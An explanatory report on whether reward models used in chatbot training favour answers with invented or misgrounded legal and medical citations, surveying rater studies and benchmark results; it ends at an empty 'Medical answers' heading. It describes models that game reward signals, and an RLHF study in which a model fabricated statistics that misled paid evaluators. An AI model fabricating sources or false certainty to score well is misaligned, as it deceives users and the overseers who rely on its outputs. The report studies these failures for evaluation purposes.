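# Whether preference-trained reward models reward fluent answers with unsupported citations

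## What does a preference-trained reward model score, and what can it not see?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers of AI chatbots use reward models in post-training, the stages that turn a language model into an assistant after its initial training on text. They use the score in place of a human opinion because a training run produces far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

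Reward models learn to score answers from people's choices between them, but choosing the better-looking of two answers doesn't require checking their facts. This hardly matters for many questions, but it can matter a lot in law and medicine, where an answer often relies on a source such as a court decision, a statute, or a clinical trial. Language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist, or real ones that are unrelated to the claim. When a reward model scores such an answer above a sound one, it makes training and evaluation favor the worse answer. How likely this is depends partly on how developers build the reward model.

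### From picks to scores

To produce the preference data used to train a reward model, a rater reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer. The rater may be a lay annotator, an expert or another language model. Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, comparing is often easier and more reliable than assigning a number. The usual record includes the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason for the choice.

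To get from picks to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that a lead in strength makes a pick likelier without making it certain:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the gap is 1. The formula then gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that raters will pick A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

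Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers use raters' picks to train the model to score answers. For each pair, the model scores both answers, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into the probability that the rater would make the pick they did. The training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31; if it trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

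The reward model is usually an existing language model with one small part added. The language model processes the question and answer and produces a long list of numbers, its internal state at the last word or end marker. The added part computes a weighted sum of that list, which is the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, and trained on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

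The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Minimising the loss teaches the model to use any feature of the text that helps predict which answer raters pick, whatever the reason it helps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. If raters never open the cited sources, their choices also contain very little information that could help the model distinguish a real citation from an invented one.

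Lambert illustrates the limits of preference with two examples. The first is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader's preference is close to the best evidence anyone could have of which is better. The second is the question of who is the president of the United States, which has a right answer whether or not a reader likes it. The training data take the same form in both cases. According to Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, most existing reward models learn from general-purpose preferences that put helpfulness, fluency and conversational quality ahead of support in the evidence.

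### What developers do with the scores

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning. The language model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In rejection sampling, a simpler method, the language model writes ten to thirty answers to each question and is then trained further on the top-scoring ones.

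In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N answers to a user's question, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training. Developers also use reward models as automatic graders to filter training data or compare systems.

All of these uses select for high scores, so a modest flaw in the scoring can have a large effect. Suppose a chatbot invents a citation in one answer out of ten, its other answers cite nothing, and the reward model's bonus for citing something outweighs every other difference between answers. If the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers, the user gets an invented citation whenever at least one of the 16 contains one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, compared with 10% without selection. Real scores mix many features, so the effect of any such bonus would be smaller.

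### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number without any reasoning. A generative judge is a language model that grades by writing a judgment, typically a short comparison of two answers followed by a verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scalar kind "discriminative", and many people call the generative kind "LLM-as-a-judge".

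Some generative judges are ordinary chatbots with a grading prompt, while others are trained to judge. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Chinese legal tasks, separates the two groups. The training can use the same human preferences that scalar models learn from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduces a dataset of human preferences and uses it to train both scalar models and generative ones that write a critique before they score.

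An advantage of a written judgment is that a person can read it to see whether the judge considered the citations at all. But the judge can discuss a citation without looking it up. Lambert reprints a widely used grading prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. It tells the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the length and order of the answers. It supplies nothing to check accuracy against. If the judge writes "the cited case supports this", it generates that sentence the same way a language model generates any other.

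### The source itself is missing

The usual reward model, whether scalar or generative, receives only the question and the answer. It does not search databases or read the cited documents. Huang and colleagues use this as their baseline setting, giving the model only the legal query and the candidate answers.

Anything the score reflects about a cited source must therefore come from the model's earlier training on text. That can be enough for a famous case. Thousands of web pages and books explain *Miranda v. Arizona*, the US decision behind the warnings that police read to suspects, so a large language model has probably learned what it is about. It will have learned little or nothing about an unpublished ruling or a clinical trial from last month. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about medicine. Judging whether a medical report is correct often means comparing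 it with outside literature, such as the biomedical papers indexed in PubMed, which requires more knowledge than a standard reward model holds in its parameters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) observes that an invented citation looks just as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check, and that most training and evaluation pipelines skip the check because it is expensive.

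A developer could train the reward model to penalize every citation, but this would lower the scores of the best answers along with the worst, because a real and relevant citation lets a lawyer or a doctor verify the claim. The information that distinguishes good citations from bad ones is outside the text that the model receives.

A reward model may prefer an answer with an invented source because of what Zhou and colleagues call a judgment bias or a judgment error. A judgment bias is a systematic response to something irrelevant to the answer's quality. The relevant kind is authority bias, in which the grader favours an answer because it cites or invokes authority, whether or not the answer is right. A judgment error is a failure to estimate quality because the grader lacks knowledge or reasoning. So the model may raise the score just because the answer appears to cite something, or it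 may mistake the invented source for a real one and give the answer the score it would deserve if the source existed. We can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

Some newer graders depart from the usual design by using more information. Franzone and colleagues give their grader retrieved passages to compare with the answer. Huang and colleagues test what happens when the grader also gets a reference answer. The OpenReward system of Hu and colleagues calls search tools before producing a judgment.

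### Three ways to lean on a source that is not there

A *fabricated citation* points to a case, statute or paper that does not exist. A *misgrounded citation* points to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. The term comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools. *Unsupported authority* is an appeal to experts, studies, rules or settled practice that neither the answer nor its sources support.

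The table below shows all three for one legal claim and one medical claim. The legal example of misgrounding is from Magesh and colleagues. The other examples are hypothetical.

| Failure | Legal claim: the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage | Medical claim: antibiotics shorten the common cold |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Cites a Supreme Court decision, with volume and page number, that the Court never issued | Cites a 2019 trial, with journal and authors, that nobody ran |
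| Misgrounded citation | Cites *Miranda v. Arizona* | Cites a real trial of antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia |
| Unsupported authority | "Constitutional scholars have long agreed on this," with no scholar named | "Leading specialists now recommend them," with no guideline named |

The legal claim is true (the right citation is *Obergefell v. Hodges*) and the medical claim is false. An answer can make a false claim or cite a source that doesn't support its claim, without doing both.

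The failures also require different checks. A search of a good database will usually expose a fabricated case, but it won't expose a misgrounded one, because that case exists. Magesh and colleagues describe asking Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool returned a real case that another judge had decided. To catch that error, someone has to open the source, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than outright invention because they are harder to spot. With unsupported authority, the checker has no reference to look up. This is worse than citing nothing, because a phrase like "specialists now recommend" implies that the claim has backing.

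### Reference answers and the gold-preference rate

To test a reward model for these errors, a researcher needs to know in advance which answer should score higher. The researcher therefore uses reference answers (called gold answers in some papers), which are accepted as correct and usually written or checked by an expert. The researcher pairs each one with a flawed answer to the same question, has the reward model score both without indicating which is which, and counts how often the reference answer scores higher.

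Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, introduce a benchmark of such pairs, RewardHackBench, and print one of them. In the example, a tenant with broken heating and mould has put a month's rent in escrow, and the landlord is trying to evict them. The reference answer covers the defences, the procedural steps and the factors courts consider, and cites no legal authority. The flawed version keeps nearly the same structure and style but adds, among other things, "*Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, 247 A.3d 711 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2020)" and a section of the California Civil Code, although the question doesn't specify which state the tenant lives in. Liu and colleagues label the additions fabricated or unsupported. The flawed version may well look more professional to a reader in a hurry.

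The gold-preference rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the reference answer strictly above the flawed one. In Liu and colleagues' version, a tie counts against the model. A model that scores the reference answer higher in 62 of 100 pairs, ties in 3 and scores the flawed answer higher in 35 has a rate of 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so a rate well below that means something in the flawed answers is reliably earning a higher score.

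The gold-preference rate is noisy on small samples, though. With only 60 pairs, a reward model that guessed at random would score between about 37% and 63% in 95% of samples. The rate also ignores the size of the score gap, so a reference answer that loses narrowly counts the same as one that loses by a wide margin. This doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the answers rank. Reinforcement learning can also respond to the size of the gap, so two reward models with the same gold-preference rate could still train a chatbot quite differently.

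## Do human raters prefer answers with citations they have not checked?

A reward model learns to copy raters' choices, so if raters favour cited answers without opening the sources, the model will learn to score answers with citations higher, whether or not the sources support the claims. Members of the public seem to choose this way. Trained researchers seem to do it less, though it isn't clear that this is because they check the sources.

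### Votes from the public

The main evidence on the public's preferences comes from Search Arena, a website for comparing chatbots that search the web. A visitor types a question, two anonymous chatbots answer side by side with clickable citations, and the visitor votes for one of them, a tie, or neither. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 12,652 votes collected over seven weeks in spring 2025.

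They then added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how strongly each feature is associated with winning. A lead in the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, so a one-unit lead would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 55%. The units are normalised, so one unit is not one citation. A lead in length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

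Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the quality of the citations mattered by downloading the pages cited in about 800 of the conversations. A language model labelled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In the irrelevant cases, the researchers found chatbots inventing connections, citing pages only loosely related to the claim, and stating inferences that drifted from what the page said.

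These are correlations, and an answer with more citations may also be better in ways the analysis leaves out. The dataset, as Miroyan and colleagues describe it, includes the votes, the conversations and the retrieved pages, but doesn't record which voters opened a link. It also doesn't cover fabricated citations very well. The chatbots cited web pages they had found by searching, so most of the bad citations were probably misgrounded.

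### Random and broken links

Two experiments come closer to showing cause, because the researchers decided who saw which citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either relevant web pages or pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

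Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations increased trust more than random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants could see a citation's web address by holding the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. They trusted these answers less than the ones they didn't check. Seeing the addresses may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check. Reading a web address takes much less effort than reading the page, so participants presumably verified claims in even fewer answers.

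Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Adding reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, whether the links were valid, broken or hallucinated. This is the closest to a direct test of how fabricated citations affect ordinary readers.

Both experiments measured trust in one answer at a time, while a reward model learns from choices between two answers. Neither experiment tested whether people more often choose the answers they trust more, though they probably do.

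### Researchers as raters

SciArena is a similar website for questions about scientific literature, and its raters know the subject. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, report 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in the task. The site gives both chatbots in a contest the same retrieved papers, then puts their answers into a uniform format.

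These raters cared much less about the number of citations, which had a coefficient of 0.039. They favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavored answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones (−0.154). A one-unit lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations would lower an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 46%, whereas on Search Arena the same lead in irrelevant citations would raise it to about 57%.

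In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and 169 comparisons made by PhD-level annotators in a second dataset, ResearchQA. They controlled for each answer's length and amount of unique content. In both datasets, raters preferred answers with a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. The effects in SciArena were small. An increase of one standard deviation in the range of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, the range of sources raised it by 11.7 points and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5.

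The ResearchQA raters also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. This is sensible because a mismatch can indicate a hallucinated source. But raters can spot a mismatch without opening any sources, so the penalty is evidence that they read the answers carefully, not that they checked the citations.

The raters in both datasets could open the cited sources, but they may not always have done so, and a researcher who recognises a paper may not need to open it. Expertise, training and the uniform format could each explain part of the gap between SciArena and Search Arena. Hou and colleagues warn that experts, too, sometimes judge citations lazily, and they recommend giving raters clear instructions about citations and tools that show the relevant passages.

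Some evidence also points the other way. *OmniScientist* (2025), which proposes a shared research system for human and AI scientists, describes votes on literature reviews in which answers with more citations consistently scored higher. A large difference in the number of citations had "an almost decisive effect on voting". Citation counts evidently influence voters even on scholarly subjects.

### Confident wording and hedges

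An answer can seem well informed because it cites a source or because it sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers marked a subset more carefully for comparison. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive.

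A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive. Cautious answers got the worst ratings, while extra assertiveness brought only a slight gain. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the preference data that developers use for training. The researchers looked for words that strengthen or weaken a claim in both the chosen and the rejected answers. Strengthening words were slightly more common in the rejected answers, so raters were penalising hedges rather than rewarding certainty. The reward model in the study also penalised hedges, giving hedged text an average score of −1.86. More recently, *One Bias After Another*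 (2026) reports that reward models' accuracy falls by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expresses uncertainty.

The honest alternative to an invented source is often a hedge, such as "I could not find a decision on this point." A rater who doesn't look up the cited case has reason to prefer the invented one, because that answer sounds more confident and appears to have a source.

### When the source is on the screen

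Even raters who have the source in front of them can miss invented evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model's scores. They trained a small language model to answer two-choice questions about a long passage and to argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which choice was right, with the passage available. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or somewhat under 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

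Wen and colleagues measured how often the evaluators approved a wrong answer before and after RLHF. They tried two reward models for the passages and ran a programming task in which ten students had ten minutes to test each program. The programming reward was simpler and was based on whether a program passed two easy tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
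|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on public chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with quotations full of statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also fabricated evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found it less convincing.

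Other researchers later examined the code and published a critique. They found that the reward models were not given the passage, so those models could not reward an answer for being correct. The language model in training was given only the first 482 tokens. The critics estimated that in more than 85% of cases this was too little to settle the question, which left the model able to do little except guess and argue well. They wrote that both problems would count as major bugs in a production training pipeline, and argued that the problems undermined the paper's claim to have found misleading behaviour under standard RLHF.

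The critics repeated the experiment with the public-votes reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy then rose above 70% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its task descriptions had been cut short.

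The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They said they had withheld the passage to simulate human raters who have no time to check a long article, and that truncation is common in popular training software. They still called the result unintended because they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

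The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training on passages, where a developer can easily supply the text. But a typical reward model doesn't receive the judgment or trial that an answer cites, so the missing text that was a bug in this experiment is normal when grading legal or medical answers. The human results also largely hold up against the critique. People who were paid to be right and had the passage on screen approved more of the model's wrong answers, whatever made it more persuasive.

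### How many raters have to check?

A small calculation shows how raters' habits turn into scores. All the figures in it are invented. Raters compare an answer containing a false citation with a sound answer that cites nothing. Those who don't check prefer the falsely cited answer 70% of the time, and those who check prefer it 10% of the time. If a share *c* of the raters check, the falsely cited answer wins this share of comparisons:

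0.7 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × c = 0.7 − 0.6c

A reward model trained on these choices learns a score gap equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. If a tenth of the raters check the citations, the falsely cited answer wins 64% of comparisons, and the gap is ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58, in its favour. Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked close to a tenth of the cited answers.

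| Share of raters who check | Falsely cited answer wins | Learned score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| A tenth | 64% | 0.58 |
| A third | 50% | 0 |
| Half | 40% | −0.41 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

The answer with a false citation keeps winning until at least a third of the raters check citations. When fewer check, they reduce the bonus for the false citation but do not remove it.

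The table is also optimistic because it assumes that every citation in the data is false. Suppose that nine in ten cited answers have a sound citation and that every rater checks. Raters prefer a soundly cited answer to an uncited one 90% of the time, but still prefer a falsely cited answer only 10% of the time. Cited answers then win 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of their comparisons. A reward model that cannot distinguish sound citations from false ones learns the same bonus for both, about 1.5 points. An invented citation would receive the full bonus even though the raters had checked every source and rejected most answers with false citations.

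## How often do reward models prefer invented authority to the reference answer?

Raters' habits suggest that reward models will learn to give higher scores to answers with citations, whether or not the sources exist. RewardHackBench, which Liu, Bo and colleagues released in June 2026, tests this by having eight scalar reward models score reference answers and flawed versions that only look more authoritative. On average, the models scored the reference answer higher in about 75% of pairs, which is much better than guessing, but they scored the flawed version at least as high in the remaining quarter.

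Accuracy also varied widely between models. When the flawed version cited made-up court cases, the best model got 61 of 62 pairs right and the worst got 21.

### How the benchmark works

Attorneys drafted or revised the questions and reference answers, which cover law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote each reference answer to add one type of flaw while keeping the length and structure. Law students reviewed each pair of answers. A pair passed if the question was realistic, the reference answer had no major errors, and the flawed version contained the intended flaw without unrelated ones. It also couldn't be obviously worse for a superficial reason such as bad grammar.

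This produced 784 pairs in eight subcategories. Liu, Bo and colleagues kept about 70% of them for final testing and used the rest to develop HARVE, the paper's method for correcting reward models.

| Subcategory | What the flawed version does | Pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Made-up sources | Cites invented US cases with a realistic court, year and volume | 89 | 62 |
| A2 Legalese padding | Keeps the conclusion but adds heavy legal jargon and Latin maxims | 99 | 69 |
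| A3 Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the answer, such as famous cases from another area of law | 96 | 67 |
| B1 Missing elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 100 | 70 |
| B2 Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 100 | 70 |
| C1 User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards the outcome the user wants | 100 | 70 |
| C2 Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with legal disclaimers | 100 | 70 |
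| C3 Hedge stripping | Removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 100 | 70 |

The benchmark also includes 419 general-purpose pairs from an older test, LLMBar. In many of these, the flawed answer is a fluent response to a different question or instruction.

The 75% average is only a rough measure of how often reward models prefer invented authority, because it combines different kinds of flawed answers. A1 consists of fabricated citations. A3 is mostly misgrounded citations, although some of the added cases sound generic and may not exist. The flawed answers in A2 reach the same legal conclusion as the reference answers but in a more pompous style, so a reward model that prefers them is rewarding worse style rather than a false claim or a bad source.

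The flawed and reference answers also differ more in length than their word counts suggest. Across the 784 pairs, the flawed answers have about 1% more words than the reference answers, and in A1 they have 5.6% more. But reward models process tokens, and a legal citation full of numbers and abbreviations breaks into many of them. In two models' training data for A1, the flawed versions were 36 and 44 tokens longer on average. In A3 they were 28 to 43 tokens longer, depending on the model, and none of the 19 training pairs matched to within five tokens. A reward model that favours longer answers could therefore get some of these pairs wrong without responding to the citations themselves.

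### Made-up cases and irrelevant ones

Each model's gold-preference rate for the three authority subcategories together fell between 55% and 90%. For made-up sources alone, the rate ranged from 33.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork-V2-Qwen3 to 98.4% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.

With only 62 test pairs, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the Skywork model runs from about 23% to 46%, so its true rate could be well above or below a third, but is probably below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed would do this badly less than 1% of the time. The lowest of eight scores probably reflects some bad luck, but the same model also got 13 of the 18 training pairs wrong, so something about the answers with invented cases was earning them higher scores.

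The interval for InternLM2 20B runs from about 91% to over 99%. All eight models scored the same 62 pairs, though, so adding more models wouldn't correct for an unusual selection of questions.

Liu, Bo and colleagues also report the number of training pairs in which the flawed version scored higher, for each model's three or four weakest subcategories. The table below shows these counts for four subcategories. A dash means the subcategory was not among that model's weakest. The last column shows the gold-preference rate across each model's weakest subcategories, which vary by model.

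| Reward model | Parameters | Made-up sources (of 18) | Citation inflation (of 19) | Missing elements (of 20) | Hedge stripping (of 20) | Rate on weakest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 13 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 52% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | – | – | 15 | 13 | 59% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 10 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 46% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | – | 5 | 7 | 6 | 74% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | – | 7 | 11 | 16 | 68% |
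| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | – | 3 | 12 | 18 | 58% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | – | 7 | 7 | 12 | 66% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | – | 6 | 6 | 6 | 73% |

On average, the models preferred the reference answer in 62% of pairs from their weakest subcategories and in 90% of pairs from the others. Made-up sources were among the weakest subcategories for only two of the eight models, while citation inflation was for seven. Those seven models got 42 of 133 citation-inflation pairs wrong, or 32%.

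The contrast is clearest in InternLM2 20B, which almost never preferred an answer with an invented case but preferred the answer with irrelevant citations in 6 of 19 pairs. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the view of Magesh and colleagues that a real source used wrongly is harder to catch than an invented one. A model trained on real case names and citations may detect a fake because it looks unusual. A famous case looks normal, so rejecting it depends on detecting that it is irrelevant to the question.

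### Does a larger model do better?

The smallest model did worst on made-up sources and the largest did best, so size seems to explain the difference. Within the InternLM2 family, the 20B model also made fewer errors than the 1.8B model on missing elements and hedge stripping.

The two 3B models are a better test because both start from the same language model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. GRM-Llama-3.2 got 10 of the 18 made-up-source pairs wrong. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 must have got about 4 or fewer wrong, because made-up sources weren't among its four weakest subcategories and its error rate on the fourth-weakest was 25%. On hedge stripping, the GRM model got all 20 training pairs wrong and the Skywork model got 6 wrong. The difference must therefore come from the preference data or the training method.

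The smaller model also did better in some other comparisons. The 8B FsfairX model made three times as many errors on hedge stripping as the 3B Skywork model. The 1.8B InternLM2 model did better on made-up sources than the 3B GRM model.

Errors tracked model size most closely in the missing elements subcategory, where the two smallest models made the most errors and the largest made the fewest. This makes sense because detecting that an answer leaves out part of a legal test requires knowledge of the test, and larger models tend to contain more knowledge. Knowledge helps less when the flaw is in the tone, or when the invented case is too obscure for any model to identify as fake.

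### Removing the caveats

Hedge stripping removes qualifications and states the conclusion as certain. For example, "a court will likely enforce this clause" might become "a court will enforce this clause". This flaw involves no citations, yet the models did worse on it than on most of the other flaws.

GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the version without caveats higher in 55 of 70 test pairs (79%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 87%). This flaw, called hedge stripping, was also among the weakest subcategories for all eight models. Together they got 101 of 160 training comparisons on it wrong (63%), which is worse than guessing.

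Length can't explain this result. The versions without caveats are 0.5% shorter on average, and for most models 16 or 17 of the 20 training pairs match in length to within five tokens. These are the most closely matched pairs in the benchmark, and they suggest that a reward model can favour false certainty even when little else in the answer changes.

It's debatable how bad each of these errors is. Some caveats are padding, and a reader could reasonably prefer an answer without them. But legal outcomes often depend on facts the question leaves out, so "likely" can be part of the correct answer. A tenant who reads that a defence "will" succeed may turn down a settlement they should have accepted.

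*One Bias After Another* reports a hedging penalty that shows the same tendency outside law, on general-knowledge, reasoning and maths questions. The researchers added a hedge to some answers ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...") and had five reward models score them. When two answers were equally wrong, the Skywork 0.6B model, which also did worst on made-up sources, scored the hedged one higher only 2% to 10% of the time, depending on the dataset. When the hedged answer was correct and the confident one was wrong, it scored the correct answer higher only 24% to 32% of the time.

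The same study also tested a larger model that RewardHackBench doesn't include, the 8B Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1, which led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered the 8B model's accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 31 for the 0.6B model. On the maths questions, the 8B model scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one nearly three-quarters of the time.

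These hedges express the writer's doubt, while a legal caveat such as "in most cases" describes the law. An ideal grader might mark down needless doubt about a sum, but it should accept a caveat that makes a legal statement true. RewardHackBench suggests that many reward models don't reliably distinguish the two.

However, reward models don't favour every answer that sounds less cautious. Only two of the eight models had safety disclaimers among their weakest subcategories, and even those two usually preferred the reference answer to one consisting of disclaimers. The models seem to have trouble with qualifications inside an otherwise useful answer.

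### What do the reference answers cite?

The made-up-source test measures different things depending on whether the reference answers contain citations. If they cite real cases, it measures whether a reward model can tell real authority from invented authority. If they cite nothing, it measures whether an answer with an invented citation scores higher than one with no citation.

The example about the tenant with broken heating pairs a reference answer that cites nothing with a flawed version that cites a California statute. The statute is real and deals with the condition of rented homes, but it can't support an answer about another state's law.

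Some of the other reference answers probably contain citations. Liu, Bo and colleagues describe citation inflation as adding "extra" citations, and say the flawed answers in burden inversion preserve the original citations. But neither subcategory replaces a real citation with an invented one.

InternLM2 20B may have achieved the best score because it detected that the invented cases were fake, or it may have given lower scores to citations in general. Its errors on citation inflation are evidence against the second explanation, because those flawed answers also contain added citations. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by replacing a real, relevant citation with an invented one and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged.

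The two answers in the tenant example also differ in completeness. GPT-5-mini had to keep the answer about the same length, so it cut other material to make room for the citations. The reference answer includes filing a timely response in court, attending the hearings and seeking legal aid. The flawed version omits all three, even though the question was about what procedural steps to take. A reward model could rank this pair correctly because the reference answer is more complete, without detecting anything wrong with the citations. If many pairs are like this, the benchmark overstates how well reward models resist invented authority.

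The results may also be distorted because attorneys wrote or revised the reference answers, while GPT-5-mini wrote the flaws. *One Bias After Another* reports that reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembles the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. A reward model that scores GPT-5-mini's style higher would make more errors on RewardHackBench, and one that scores it lower would make fewer.

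This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because GPT-5-mini planted the flaws in all eight subcategories, yet the same reward model often did well on one and badly on another. The GRM model, for example, got every hedge-stripping training pair wrong but missed only 3 of 19 citation-inflation pairs. Still, planted flaws may differ from the mistakes chatbots make on their own. A case that a chatbot invents while trying to answer a question may be more or less plausible than one a model was told to insert.

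### Newer reward models

The eight models in RewardHackBench are all open, have at most 20 billion parameters and mostly date from 2024. The companies behind the leading chatbots generally don't release their reward models, so the results may not apply to those models.

Newer open models are much better at some related tasks. RM-Bench is a general test of whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a subtly wrong one. In its hard setting, the correct answer also has the plainer style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the Skywork-V2 models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters choose correctly 55% and 68% of the time in this setting. The 8B model that RewardHackBench leaves out reaches 87%, and a version trained on a larger set of preferences reaches 94%. Polished style affects these models less, and they might also do well on answers that cite made-up sources.

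A high RM-Bench score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will reject made-up sources. The older Skywork 8B model, which RewardHackBench includes, averages 65% on RM-Bench, compared with 74% for the Skywork 0.6B model, but it does better on made-up sources. The 0.6B model got 13 of 18 training pairs wrong, while the older 8B model can have got only about 3 wrong. The strongest Skywork model is also biased against hedging, so a model can improve a great deal on general tests and keep this bias.

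*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares some authors with RewardHackBench, tested five scalar reward models, including GRM-Llama-3.2 and RM-Mistral. One of its tests used JudgeBiasBench, the set of pairs that Zhou and colleagues developed to measure judgment biases. Before any correction, the models chose the better answer in 58% to 74% of pairs. These figures are averages over seven biases, including authority, so they can't show how much of the error comes from citations or appeals to experts.

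The same study built a test from 1,000 public chatbot votes in which people preferred one answer to another that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. The reward models agreed with the voters only 33% of the time on average. Because the researchers picked only votes for the shorter answer, this figure doesn't measure how often the models agree with people overall. But it shows that a reward model can favour a longer, more elaborate answer when people prefer the shorter one.

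The legal benchmarks by Huang and colleagues and Franzone and colleagues also include scalar reward models, and they test legal judgment more broadly.

### Medical answers

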